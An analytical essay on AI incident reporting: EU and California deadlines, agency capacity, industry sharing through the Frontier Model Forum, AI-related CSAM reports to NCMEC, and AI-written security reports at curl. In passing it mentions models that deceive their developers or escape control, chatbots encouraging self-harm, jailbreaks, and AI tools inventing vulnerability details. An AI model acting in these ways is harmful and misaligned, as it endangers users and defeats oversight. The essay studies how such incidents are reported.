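The event that starts the reporting period matters more here than the period's length. California's ordinary deadline is only five days longer than the European one for a death, but the developer's report is due 16 days later because the developer must first recognise that it lost control of the model. A company that investigates slowly therefore gets more time to report. The company also makes the first triage decision, since it decides whether an event meets the definition, and the agency never sees the events the company rejects.

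### What a company knows when the deadline arrives

European reports come in stages, as drug companies' expedited reports on side effects often do. Under the code, the initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The root cause can come in a later report. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In the ambulance case, the developer could send a complete initial report on day 19 without knowing about the February update. If it resolved the incident on day 60, its final report would be due on day 120.

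California requires far less. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. An official can read this in two minutes, but an expert can't tell from it whether the same failure is likely to happen again.

Short deadlines also produce more false alarms, because developers have less time to rule out mistaken suspicions. In an invented example, developers suspect 100 incidents a year, of which 40 are real. They rule out 15 of the false ones within three days and 50 within 15 days, so officials receive 85 reports under a three-day deadline and 50 under a 15-day deadline. If each report takes six hours to review, the shorter deadline adds 210 hours of work a year, but officials hear about the 40 real incidents up to 12 days earlier.

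The 12 days matter that much only if the danger is continuing. They could save lives if the faulty model is still ranking emergency calls, but they make little difference if the developer has already withdrawn it. California's 24-hour rule makes this distinction. The European deadlines depend mainly on the type of harm, so a death involving software that nobody uses any more has a shorter outer limit than a serious injury involving software still in use. The requirement to report "immediately" once a link is established or reasonably likely partly offsets this, but it is much harder to enforce than a fixed number of days.

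Article 73 also forbids a supplier from altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation until it has told the authorities. A supplier that wants to fix the ambulance software immediately therefore has good reason to report early, even if it has little information.

### The agencies' side of the deadline

Under Article 73, the national authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a report. If the ambulance software's supplier reports on day 14, officials have until day 21. The developer finds the cause on day 20, but under the code it has about four weeks from its initial report to send an update. The officials may therefore have to decide whether to take an emergency system out of service without knowing what is wrong with it. They would need someone who can judge from an incomplete report whether the error is likely to recur, and someone who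 knows what ambulance dispatchers would do without the software.

Many national authorities were not ready to receive reports in 2026, and the European Union cited delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Article 73 also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did not appear until 26 September, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The postponement gives the authorities over a year to hire people before the first Article 73 reports are likely to arrive.

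The AI Office, part of the Commission, will receive some of these reports directly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the model developer in the example had sold the ambulance software itself, its report would have gone to the AI Office, which would have had to pass the information promptly to a national authority. This arrangement puts scarce model expertise in one place instead of 27, but the member states still have the knowledge of ambulance services.

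The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process, and lets it appoint outside experts or borrow specialists from national authorities that agree. The Office can recover its costs from companies only when they have broken the rules. The public budget therefore has to pay for reviewing honest reports that reveal no violation, and a good reporting system should produce many of them.

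In California, companies and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal that the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. Five developers would send 20 summaries a year, and each could take an expert far longer to assess than a four-part incident report. The law also restricts reports on internal use to staff who need to know, which sensibly protects secrets but makes it harder to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

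The most urgent reports in California may bypass the Office of Emergency Services. A developer must warn of imminent danger within 24 hours and can do so by calling the police, who have the power to act but probably have nobody on duty who understands frontier models. The office could help by keeping a list of specialists for police to call at night.

Some incidents will also reach several agencies at once. In the version of the ambulance case that involves a loss of control, the national authority, the AI Office, California and New York would each receive a report on the same death. Unless they agreed on who would investigate, all four would look for the same few experts.

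### The warning about capacity

Before California passed SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named institutional capacity as one of three main challenges for incident reporting, alongside defining what to report and getting companies to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which they wrote this, was requested by Governor Gavin Newsom. They warned that an agency needs staff and money for as long as the system runs, and that investigations may be expensive. They cited an estimate that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents, but they thought the benefits would probably far exceed the cost.

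The comparison is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because CISA's scheme covers organisations across all critical infrastructure, while only a few companies train frontier models. Even so, 1 per cent of $2 billion, spread over ten years, is $2 million a year, which would pay for ten specialists at $200,000 each. Ten specialists could be plenty under California's narrow definition but far too few under a broad one.

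Bommasani and colleagues also list low cost to government as an advantage of incident reporting, since an agency can wait for reports instead of monitoring companies itself. This is consistent with their warning only if receiving reports and reviewing them are budgeted separately. A portal is cheap, but a state that pays for the portal and not for reviewers will collect reports that nobody has time to investigate.

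California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report to the legislature on the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has "reviewed". The first is due on 1 January 2027 and should provide California's first public figures. If the office counts only reviewed incidents, the total will leave out any backlog of unread reports. The office could make the backlog visible by also publishing the number of reports received and the median time from arrival to decision.

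A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because companies may fail to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting, such as for vaccine reactions. CalMatters (2025) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a large developer could lose in court if its report helped victims sue. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

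### How much a law should cover

A narrow definition protects reviewers from overload. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried the important reports, and then reviewing the definition periodically. But the best evidence for widening the definition comes from incidents it excludes. Officials who receive two reports a year will also get little practice at judging them.

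Sidhu and colleagues discuss the work of Dixon and Frase, researchers who argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Advocates of broad reporting say it would strengthen oversight of emerging risks. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could also increase the burden on authorities, especially if people have to review each report.

The review burden would depend mostly on the number of near misses. The OECD's news monitor identifies roughly 3,700 to 11,000 incidents and hazards a year. If each report took two hours to read, 4 to 12 full-time reviewers could read a report on every one, which a national government could afford. Near misses could be far more numerous. If one user in a million had a near miss each week, a single chatbot with 500 million users would generate 26,000 reports a year, enough to occupy 29 reviewers.

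Instead of reading all 26,000 reports, regulators could ask each company for a count every quarter and the full details of 50 cases chosen at random, which would take 100 hours to review. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already accepts "individual or aggregate data on near misses", but only where they appear connected to a serious incident. A random sample would miss most rare and novel failures, so companies would still have to report any near miss that could have killed someone.

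Several proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reports. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a 2024 proposal by Dixon and Frase with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could volunteer others, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to report what they see. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as safety boards do for transport accidents. Such an agency would address the shortage of expertise more directly than another reporting channel, because its investigators would gain experience across many cases.

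Bommasani and colleagues favour a similar mix, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also suggest excusing developers from some reporting if they test a model enough before release and publish a summary. This is risky because incident reports are most valuable for failures that testing didn't anticipate.

California has a version of the mixed system, because anyone can use its portal. But members of the public will rarely know about a stolen model or one that deceived its developer. They are much more likely to report harms like the ambulance death, which the definition excludes. If officials simply reject those reports, the public channel will create work without adding much knowledge. Officials could instead tally them by type of harm, which could show the legislature where the definition is too narrow.

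### Plans for a federal system

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define terms such as hazard, misuse, safety incident and security incident, and create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, expects the terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

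McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and expand once they can handle more. Governments have decades of experience in coordinating security reports, and companies generally accept that sharing them is in everyone's interest. Companies have more reason to fight a law that requires reports of harm, because of the risk of lawsuits. The advice is politically sound, but a system limited to security incidents would exclude the ambulance death and most of what the AI Incident Database records, including invented citations and voice-cloning scams.

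Raunak and Cihon outline two workstreams that NIST plans on AI incidents. One will update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks such as model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection. The other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse and malfunction range from help with a biological weapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm.

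The first workstream can build on an existing profession. Speakers at the NIST workshop on these plans in May 2026 included the heads of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike and at Amazon's cloud business. The second workstream needs people from fields that have never shared a procedure. For example, a virologist would assess the weapon and a psychiatrist the delusions. Responders who know only the first kind of incident might check the ambulance software for an intruder, find none and close the case. Better guidance could prevent that mistake, but requiring the supplier to report the death would take a law.

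## Sharing reports across organisations: the Frontier Model Forum and the CyberTipline

A report to a regulator may never reach other companies whose models have the same flaw. Six AI companies have agreed to tell each other about such flaws voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation online, is much larger. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and companies are legally required to report to it.

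### What six AI companies agreed to exchange

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is a continuous exchange meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

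If a prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, sending the prompt to a competitor is information sharing, telling a regulator that someone has died because of it is incident reporting, and blocking it is incident response. The Frontier Model Forum wants agencies to build their ability to respond alongside any duty to report. It also wants near misses and minor events to go through voluntary channels, so that they don't bury serious reports. That is sensible for triage, but it also suits the forum's members, who would otherwise have to report more to governments.

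Members can share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as the methods of someone trying to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking. Only the six members have received this information so far, though the forum plans a trial with other frontier developers. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

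There is some evidence that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, lists security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks among the things they have exchanged. The forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting. But companies have a commercial reason to stop copying, so this example is weak evidence of whether they would share findings that embarrass them.

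Outsiders can check almost none of it. The forum has published neither the agreement nor the number of items exchanged, and it reports "concrete safety and security improvements" without describing any. Outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reaches the other five companies within a day or after three months, or whether one member contributes most of the material while another only reads it. The forum could answer both questions, without revealing any jailbreaks, by publishing the median delay and how many items each member sent.

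### From an AI company to the police

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement of children and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that has run the CyberTipline since 1998.

Suppose someone uploads an abusive image to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software detects it, and an employee may look at it. OpenAI then sends NCMEC a report. According to OpenAI's account of its child safety reporting in early 2025, the report may include the image and details of the user and the child. NCMEC's systems compare the image with those its analysts have already labelled. If the image is new and someone at OpenAI has viewed it, an NCMEC analyst can open it and record the type of abuse and the child's estimated age. NCMEC also tries to locate the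 user.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that a report becomes a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, and "informational" if it has too little information or is about an image that has gone viral. If the user appears to be in Ohio, for example, the report goes to a task force there, whose detectives can close it, investigate it or pass it to local police. Most reports go abroad, since 77 per cent in 2025 involved users outside the United States. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports that year, about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

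The number of reports is larger than the number of cases because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, and it also counts supplements to earlier reports.

### A million reports from Amazon

NCMEC has counted reports connected with generative AI since 2023. The totals come from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, and the exact Amazon figure comes from Amazon's report for 2025.

| Year | AI-related reports | From Amazon's scans of training data |
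|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | Not published |
| 2024 | 67,000 | Not published |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | 1,098,047 |
| 2026 | No total yet | No total yet |

Only partial figures are available for 2026. In a letter to the US Senate, Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for xAI, wrote that the company had sent over 127,000 reports by 22 April, compared with 135,000 in all of 2025. That is about three times the 2025 daily rate.

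Amazon's million reports came from checking images on the public web before using them to train its models. Its software compared each image with a database of known CSAM. Amazon set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything. It reported the matches to NCMEC with almost no information about where the images came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg, "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports" (republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026).

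When people at Amazon eventually reviewed the matches, they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or one in 251. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. At one minute per image, the review would have taken about 18,300 hours, or a year's work for ten people. NCMEC couldn't have done the review itself, because the reports contained neither the images nor their hashes. In January 2026 an Amazon spokesperson said the company lacked the data for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the images. Amazon later recovered at least some of the missing data and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images.

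The reports also misled the public. The CyberTipline form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked for images found in AI training data. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the New York Times then reported in July 2025 that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. None of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image, but the mistake went uncorrected for six months and was repeated in a press release for a Senate bill. Pfefferkorn adds that Amazon's AI division had filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If these came from similar scans, the 2024 total is inflated too.

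NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts about 330,000 of the remaining reports from 2025 by how AI was involved:

| How AI was involved | Reports |
|---|---|
| User altered or manipulated an abusive file with AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Unclear from the report | Over 133,000 |
| User tried to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Company found CSAM in training data (excluding Amazon) | Over 12,000 |
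| User generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other, such as grooming in chats | Over 3,000 |

In figures published in March 2026, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. This total includes the 145,000 reports without a text prompt, which NCMEC elsewhere describes more loosely as users "engaging" with a file, so some of those people may have made nothing new. Excluding those reports leaves 37,000. These figures make Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that such reports were "very low-volume" look too optimistic.

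At least 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports gave investigators nothing to act on. The number was probably higher at first, because more than 90 per cent of xAI's reports originally contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. However, NCMEC may not have counted all of those reports as AI-related. The 133,000 unclear reports are a separate problem, since police may be able to find a user without knowing how that person used AI.

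### Why police could not rank the reports

Police were struggling with the CyberTipline before AI companies added much to it. For a study published in April 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people from technology companies, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. It found that officers had too many reports to investigate, but that the deeper problem was choosing between them. The observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* gives the example of two reports that each describe a person who uploaded a single image. One leads nowhere and the other leads to someone who is still abusing a child, but an officer could not have known from the reports which to investigate.

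*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imaginary detective who arrives at work to find eight new reports. Three concern a well-known meme that is illegal to share, although the child in it does not need rescuing, and closing them takes 15 minutes. The detective spends half an hour on a report about a horrific video before realising that the same user was the subject of an earlier report, already sent to local police. Another file requires a search warrant and turns out to be the same meme. The paper's interviews support the claim that each of these problems occurs, but they can't show how much time real detectives lose to them.

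The warrant was necessary because a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that police need one to open a reported file unless someone at the company viewed it first. Other courts have allowed police to rely on a match with known CSAM. A 2016 ruling treats NCMEC as part of the government under search law. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, the companies' searches might become government searches, and a court could exclude the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitated to put its advice in writing, though it probably knows better than anyone what makes a report useful.

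More detectives would have processed more reports, but they would still have had to guess which of the two uploaders to investigate. To choose correctly, they needed better information from companies and from NCMEC, which was losing engineers to technology companies that paid more.

### What has changed since 2024

Congress passed the REPORT Act within days of the Stanford study. Companies must now keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to get to each case. Before, companies had often deleted the material by the time police asked for it. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, also notes that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, published a free guide to filing useful reports. Because the guide doesn't come from NCMEC, it avoids the legal problem with official advice. But the Act also requires companies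 to report enticement and trafficking as well as CSAM, so police have more cases to get to. Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025.

Reports have improved more recently. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, and in August NCMEC told him that the companies had "significantly improved" their reporting. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and includes web addresses and the files. xAI includes the prompts users wrote to generate images. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* credits the inquiry with the improvement, but xAI says it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, three months before the inquiry began. The committee's summary doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use,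 so the size of the improvement is unknown.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced training and software for police who work on child safety, in addition to the reports the company already sends. The first tool helps police read long chat logs and the records that companies hand over under legal orders. It looks for connections, builds timelines and links each finding to the source material so an officer can check it. This could save many hours on a case that police have already chosen to investigate. It will help less when a detective must choose between two nearly identical reports that contain no chat logs.

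OpenAI also released a free image classifier for approved organisations, which could reduce the number of images sent for review. The company estimated that it would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so reviewers would open 520 images instead of 1,000, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Results elsewhere will depend on what people upload. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

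### When sharing saves expert time

Sharing saves the most time when many organisations would otherwise repeat the same work. Companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, but only 21.2 million were unique. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Once an analyst has labelled an image, software recognises later copies, so nobody has to look at it again. NCMEC shares 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review each image at least three times before adding it to the list, and the companies can then use those judgments without repeating the review.

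A shared analysis of a jailbreak works in a similar way, except that people have to read it. It saves time overall when

m × A > W + n × R,

where A is the time the analysis takes, m is the number of recipients who would otherwise have done it themselves, W is the time to write it up, n is the number of recipients and R is the time each spends reading it.

Suppose one company spends 20 hours analysing a jailbreak and four writing it up, and five other companies each spend an hour reading the report. Sharing takes nine hours in total. It saves 91 hours overall if the jailbreak works on all six companies' models and each would otherwise have investigated it, but wastes the nine hours if the jailbreak exploits a quirk of one model. With 60 recipients, sharing takes 64 hours, and at least four of them would have to need the analysis for it to save time. On these numbers, the Frontier Model Forum's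 narrow scope makes sense, and the Forum should be wary of circulating every minor finding as it admits more companies.

Sharing moves the backlog to the recipient when the sender skips a step that only the sender can do easily. NCMEC, for example, could not look at Amazon's images as Amazon itself could. If a company recognises a meme and ticks a box on the form, American police can easily set the report aside. Otherwise, a detective spends about five minutes on each such report. Police may also not have to apply for a warrant if an employee opens a file before reporting it, but many companies automate their reports, partly to spare staff from seeing the abuse.

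The law gives companies little reason to take on this work. They can be fined for failing to report, but face almost no penalty for a vague or mistaken report. NCMEC has responded by naming companies whose reports mostly fail to show where the offence happened. It says three of the 12 companies on its 2025 list, Amazon's AI division, Grindr and xAI, had improved considerably by early 2026. Publicity may have helped, but NCMEC was also pressing all three in private.

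Batching reports is an easier fix. The chat platform Discord told the Senate that it would combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. This works when someone shares the same image repeatedly in one evening, but urgent cases, such as a child in immediate danger, need a separate route because they can't wait 12 hours.

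### Liability, privacy and competition

When Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, the plan was for companies and governments to collect incidents too and exchange them. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened. McGregor blames product liability. Anyone who sues for damages has to show harm, and plaintiffs can demand incident records as evidence of it during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. After that verdict, a company lawyer would probably advise against writing a frank account of how a chatbot hurt someone.

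Companies send the CyberTipline millions of reports, but the law requires them to, and most of the reports describe a crime by a user. A report that a chatbot encouraged a suicide describes a possible defect in the company's own product. McGregor's account fits this difference well, so the CyberTipline is probably not a counterexample, although the legal duty alone could explain much of the reporting.

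Companies keep complaints, bug reports and records of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". McGregor suggests having in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would help the company fix its own product but wouldn't inform competitors whose products have the same fault.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that companies share less when they fear lawsuits, and adds that they also fear regulators. It recommends that taking part in an exchange not accidentally trigger a duty to report to the government. Taken too far, this exemption would let a company tell its competitors about a serious incident without telling any public authority. Lawmakers could avoid that by protecting what a company says in the exchange while keeping any duty to report the incident itself.

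Privacy is a bigger obstacle to sharing warnings about dangerous users than to sharing jailbreaks, because a company can usually describe a jailbreak without identifying anyone, while a warning about a user is useless without a name or an account. The forum's agreement covers threats to AI models, and none of its published categories clearly covers violent users. For child exploitation, companies can exchange signals about accounts through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme that OpenAI has begun to take part in. A similar programme for violence might have warned other AI companies about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had said she would switch to their products. It would also spread mistakes, because a novelist wrongly banned by one company could lose access to other companies' chatbots too.

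Competition makes sharing harder. Antitrust law limits what rivals may tell each other, so the forum had to build legal and technical safeguards before members could exchange anything. A report of a dangerous capability may also show a competitor how advanced an unreleased model is. The agreement's limits on use are meant to prevent the competitor from exploiting this, but the company that shared the report would be unlikely to notice a breach inside the competitor's laboratory.

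### Common formats and practice runs

Even organisations that are willing to share reports waste time if they describe the same event differently. For example, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's news monitor give dates 12 days apart for Sullivan & Cromwell's invented citations. Software that matched records by date would count two incidents, and someone would have to read both records to find the mistake.

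The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is meant to prevent this. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can collect comparable information while adapting the details to their own laws. McGregor says the framework builds on foundations that the AI Incident Database helped lay. It also led to work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, the European and international standards bodies.

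A common format works only if its categories are clear. Separate boxes for training data, generated images and prompts would have prevented most of the confusion over Amazon's reports. Chat logs also need their own field. In 2024 the CyberTipline form didn't have one, so some companies attached chats as files. Police might need a warrant to read a file that nobody at the company had opened.

Security and safety specialists also want different things from a report. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse, writing for the OECD, warn that forcing one group's methods on the other slows adoption. A short set of shared fields, with extra ones for each group, would probably meet less resistance than a single long form.

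No reporting format can ensure that companies fill it in. Amazon used the same form as everyone else but left out nearly everything useful. Since October 2023 companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated, but by the end of 2025 they had marked only about 11,000, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising its reporting system over several years, but that the quality of reports will still depend on the information companies choose to give.

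Organisations can also practise sharing before they need to. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system to identify what they would need to tell each other and whom they would contact, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

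Such practice saves time during an attack because nobody has to search for the right contact or ask a lawyer what they may disclose. CISA's exercise dealt only with incidents that threaten the security of computer systems and their data. A company that learns its chatbot has helped someone plan a poisoning would need different contacts, starting with a toxicologist and the police.

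## AI-written vulnerability reports at the curl project

Software projects have taken security reports from strangers for decades, and since late 2023 AI has written a growing share of them. The effects are unusually easy to follow at curl, a free program and code library that moves data across the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has published figures on the reports as they arrived, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts on his blog. He estimates that curl runs in about 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and medical devices.

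### Seven reviewers

Seven people read curl's security reports. Three or four of them work on each report, and each person spends between 30 minutes and three hours on it, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Stenberg works on curl full time, at least 50 hours a week, but he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. No company owns the project, and support contracts pay for some of the work.

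The reviewers first decide whether the report describes a security flaw, an ordinary bug or neither. If it is a security flaw, they rate it low, medium, high or critical, write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw and publish an advisory. According to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), this takes "hours to days per issue", and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Most of the time therefore goes into judging the report.

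Two cases show why it is hard to judge whether a bug is a vulnerability. In 2022 someone reported that a malicious server could break off a message halfway and leave curl checking the dead connection forever. Stenberg, in a post later collected with *The pressure* (2026), called this an ordinary bug, because a server can always keep a program waiting by sending nothing, and the bug seriously affected only programs that had set no time limit. The reporter disagreed. In 2026 the team learned that a website could add a full stop to the end of its address and get curl to accept a cookie meant for every site under "co.uk". The team classed this as a vulnerability, although it looks more trivial than an endless loop.

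### Fabricated reports

Bad reports were common before AI, but they took little effort to reject. The project began paying for confirmed vulnerabilities in April 2019. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 described other bugs. The remaining two-thirds were worthless, and Stenberg compared them to the most stupid spam emails.

AI made worthless reports look better. One early report claimed that details of an unreleased fix had leaked. Its writer mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so the team closed it quickly. Another, submitted on 28 December 2023, was written in good English and proposed a patch for a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and couldn't find the bug. He then questioned the reporter, received more invented details,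 and closed the report that afternoon.

By July 2025, about 20 per cent of the year's reports were obvious AI fabrications, which Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5 per cent described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15 per cent in earlier years. The true share of fabrications was probably higher, because Stenberg suspected that AI had also produced many of the bad reports he couldn't attribute to it.

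In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). But in his weekly email of 13 December 2025, he reported that researchers using AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

### Good reports, and far more of them

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Few reports arrived for several weeks, then in March they returned in greater numbers and were much better. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg reported an average of one every 20 hours. He has put the 2026 rate at about double that of 2025, which implies about one report every 40 hours in 2025.

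| | 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between reports | About 40 hours | 20 hours (April) |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | Under 5% | 15–16% (spring) |
| Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities | Not published | About 43% |
| Obvious AI fabrications | About 20% | Almost none |

The spring confirmation rate comes from a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The 43 per cent figure is an average for 2026 up to November.

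Reporters now usually include a reproducer, a script that triggers the bug. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, and AI can now do it in a prompt or two. But AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. They try strange sequences of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, then describe the result as a security flaw even if no real program would use that sequence.

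The largest batch, a single automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities, came on 5 November 2026, after curl had signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He also noted that the team had recently raised its bar for a low-severity flaw, which partly explains the low confirmation rate.

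### The hours in a month of reports

Better reports can take more work to review because reviewers can't dismiss them early. Reviewers can close a fabricated report once they find that the function it names doesn't exist. If the bug is real and the report's script works, they have to work out who could exploit the bug, under what conditions, and whether anyone uses curl that way.

Stenberg has not published total hours, but they can be roughly estimated by assuming that the team as a whole spends two hours on an obvious fabrication, five on any other report that turns out not to be a vulnerability, and 16 on a confirmed vulnerability, including the patch and the advisory. The first two figures fall within the 1.5 to 12 hours per report that Stenberg's numbers imply, but the third is a guess.

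| Reports in a month | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fabrications | 4 (8 hours) | 0 |
| Others that are not vulnerabilities | 13 (65 hours) | 30 (150 hours) |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 (16 hours) | 6 (96 hours) |
| Total | 18 (89 hours) | 36 (246 hours) |

Handling twice as many reports takes nearly three times as long. The ratio hardly changes whether the middle group takes two hours per report or ten. If Stenberg has 50 hours a week and each of the other six has three, the team has about 290 hours a month. In spring 2026, the reports would have left about 45 of those hours for everything else. That fits Stenberg's statement in May that he was spending almost all his days on reports. His wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

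On the same figures, the review time per confirmed vulnerability fell from 89 hours to 41, yet the team was much closer to collapse. Better reports would have solved most of its problem in 2025, but by 2026 the reports had improved and the team was short of people who knew curl well enough to judge them.

### What the project tried

In May 2025 curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who submitted a fabricated report. Neither measure visibly reduced the number of reports, which kept rising through the year. A banned reporter can open a new account within minutes, and Stenberg thought there were a thousand more like each one. He considered charging a fee to submit a report but decided that international payments and refunds would create more work and that the fee would deter some people with real findings.

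Ending the payments seemed to work at first. Stenberg wrote in early 2026 that the flood had "dried out substantially", but the project had changed platforms at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The relief lasted only until March. The number of genuine finds did not fall. In nearly seven years, the bounty had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000. By late November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 that year, most of them after the payments ended. Better AI tools explain much of this, as do companies that have reasons other than a bounty to look for vulnerabilities. Engineers at Aisle, a security firm that advertises its results, have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities.

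Curl moved from HackerOne, a service for handling security reports, to the reporting feature on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The move was a mistake because GitHub's feature had no labels for marking fabrications and no way to publish rejected reports or write notes that only the team could see. Curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March.
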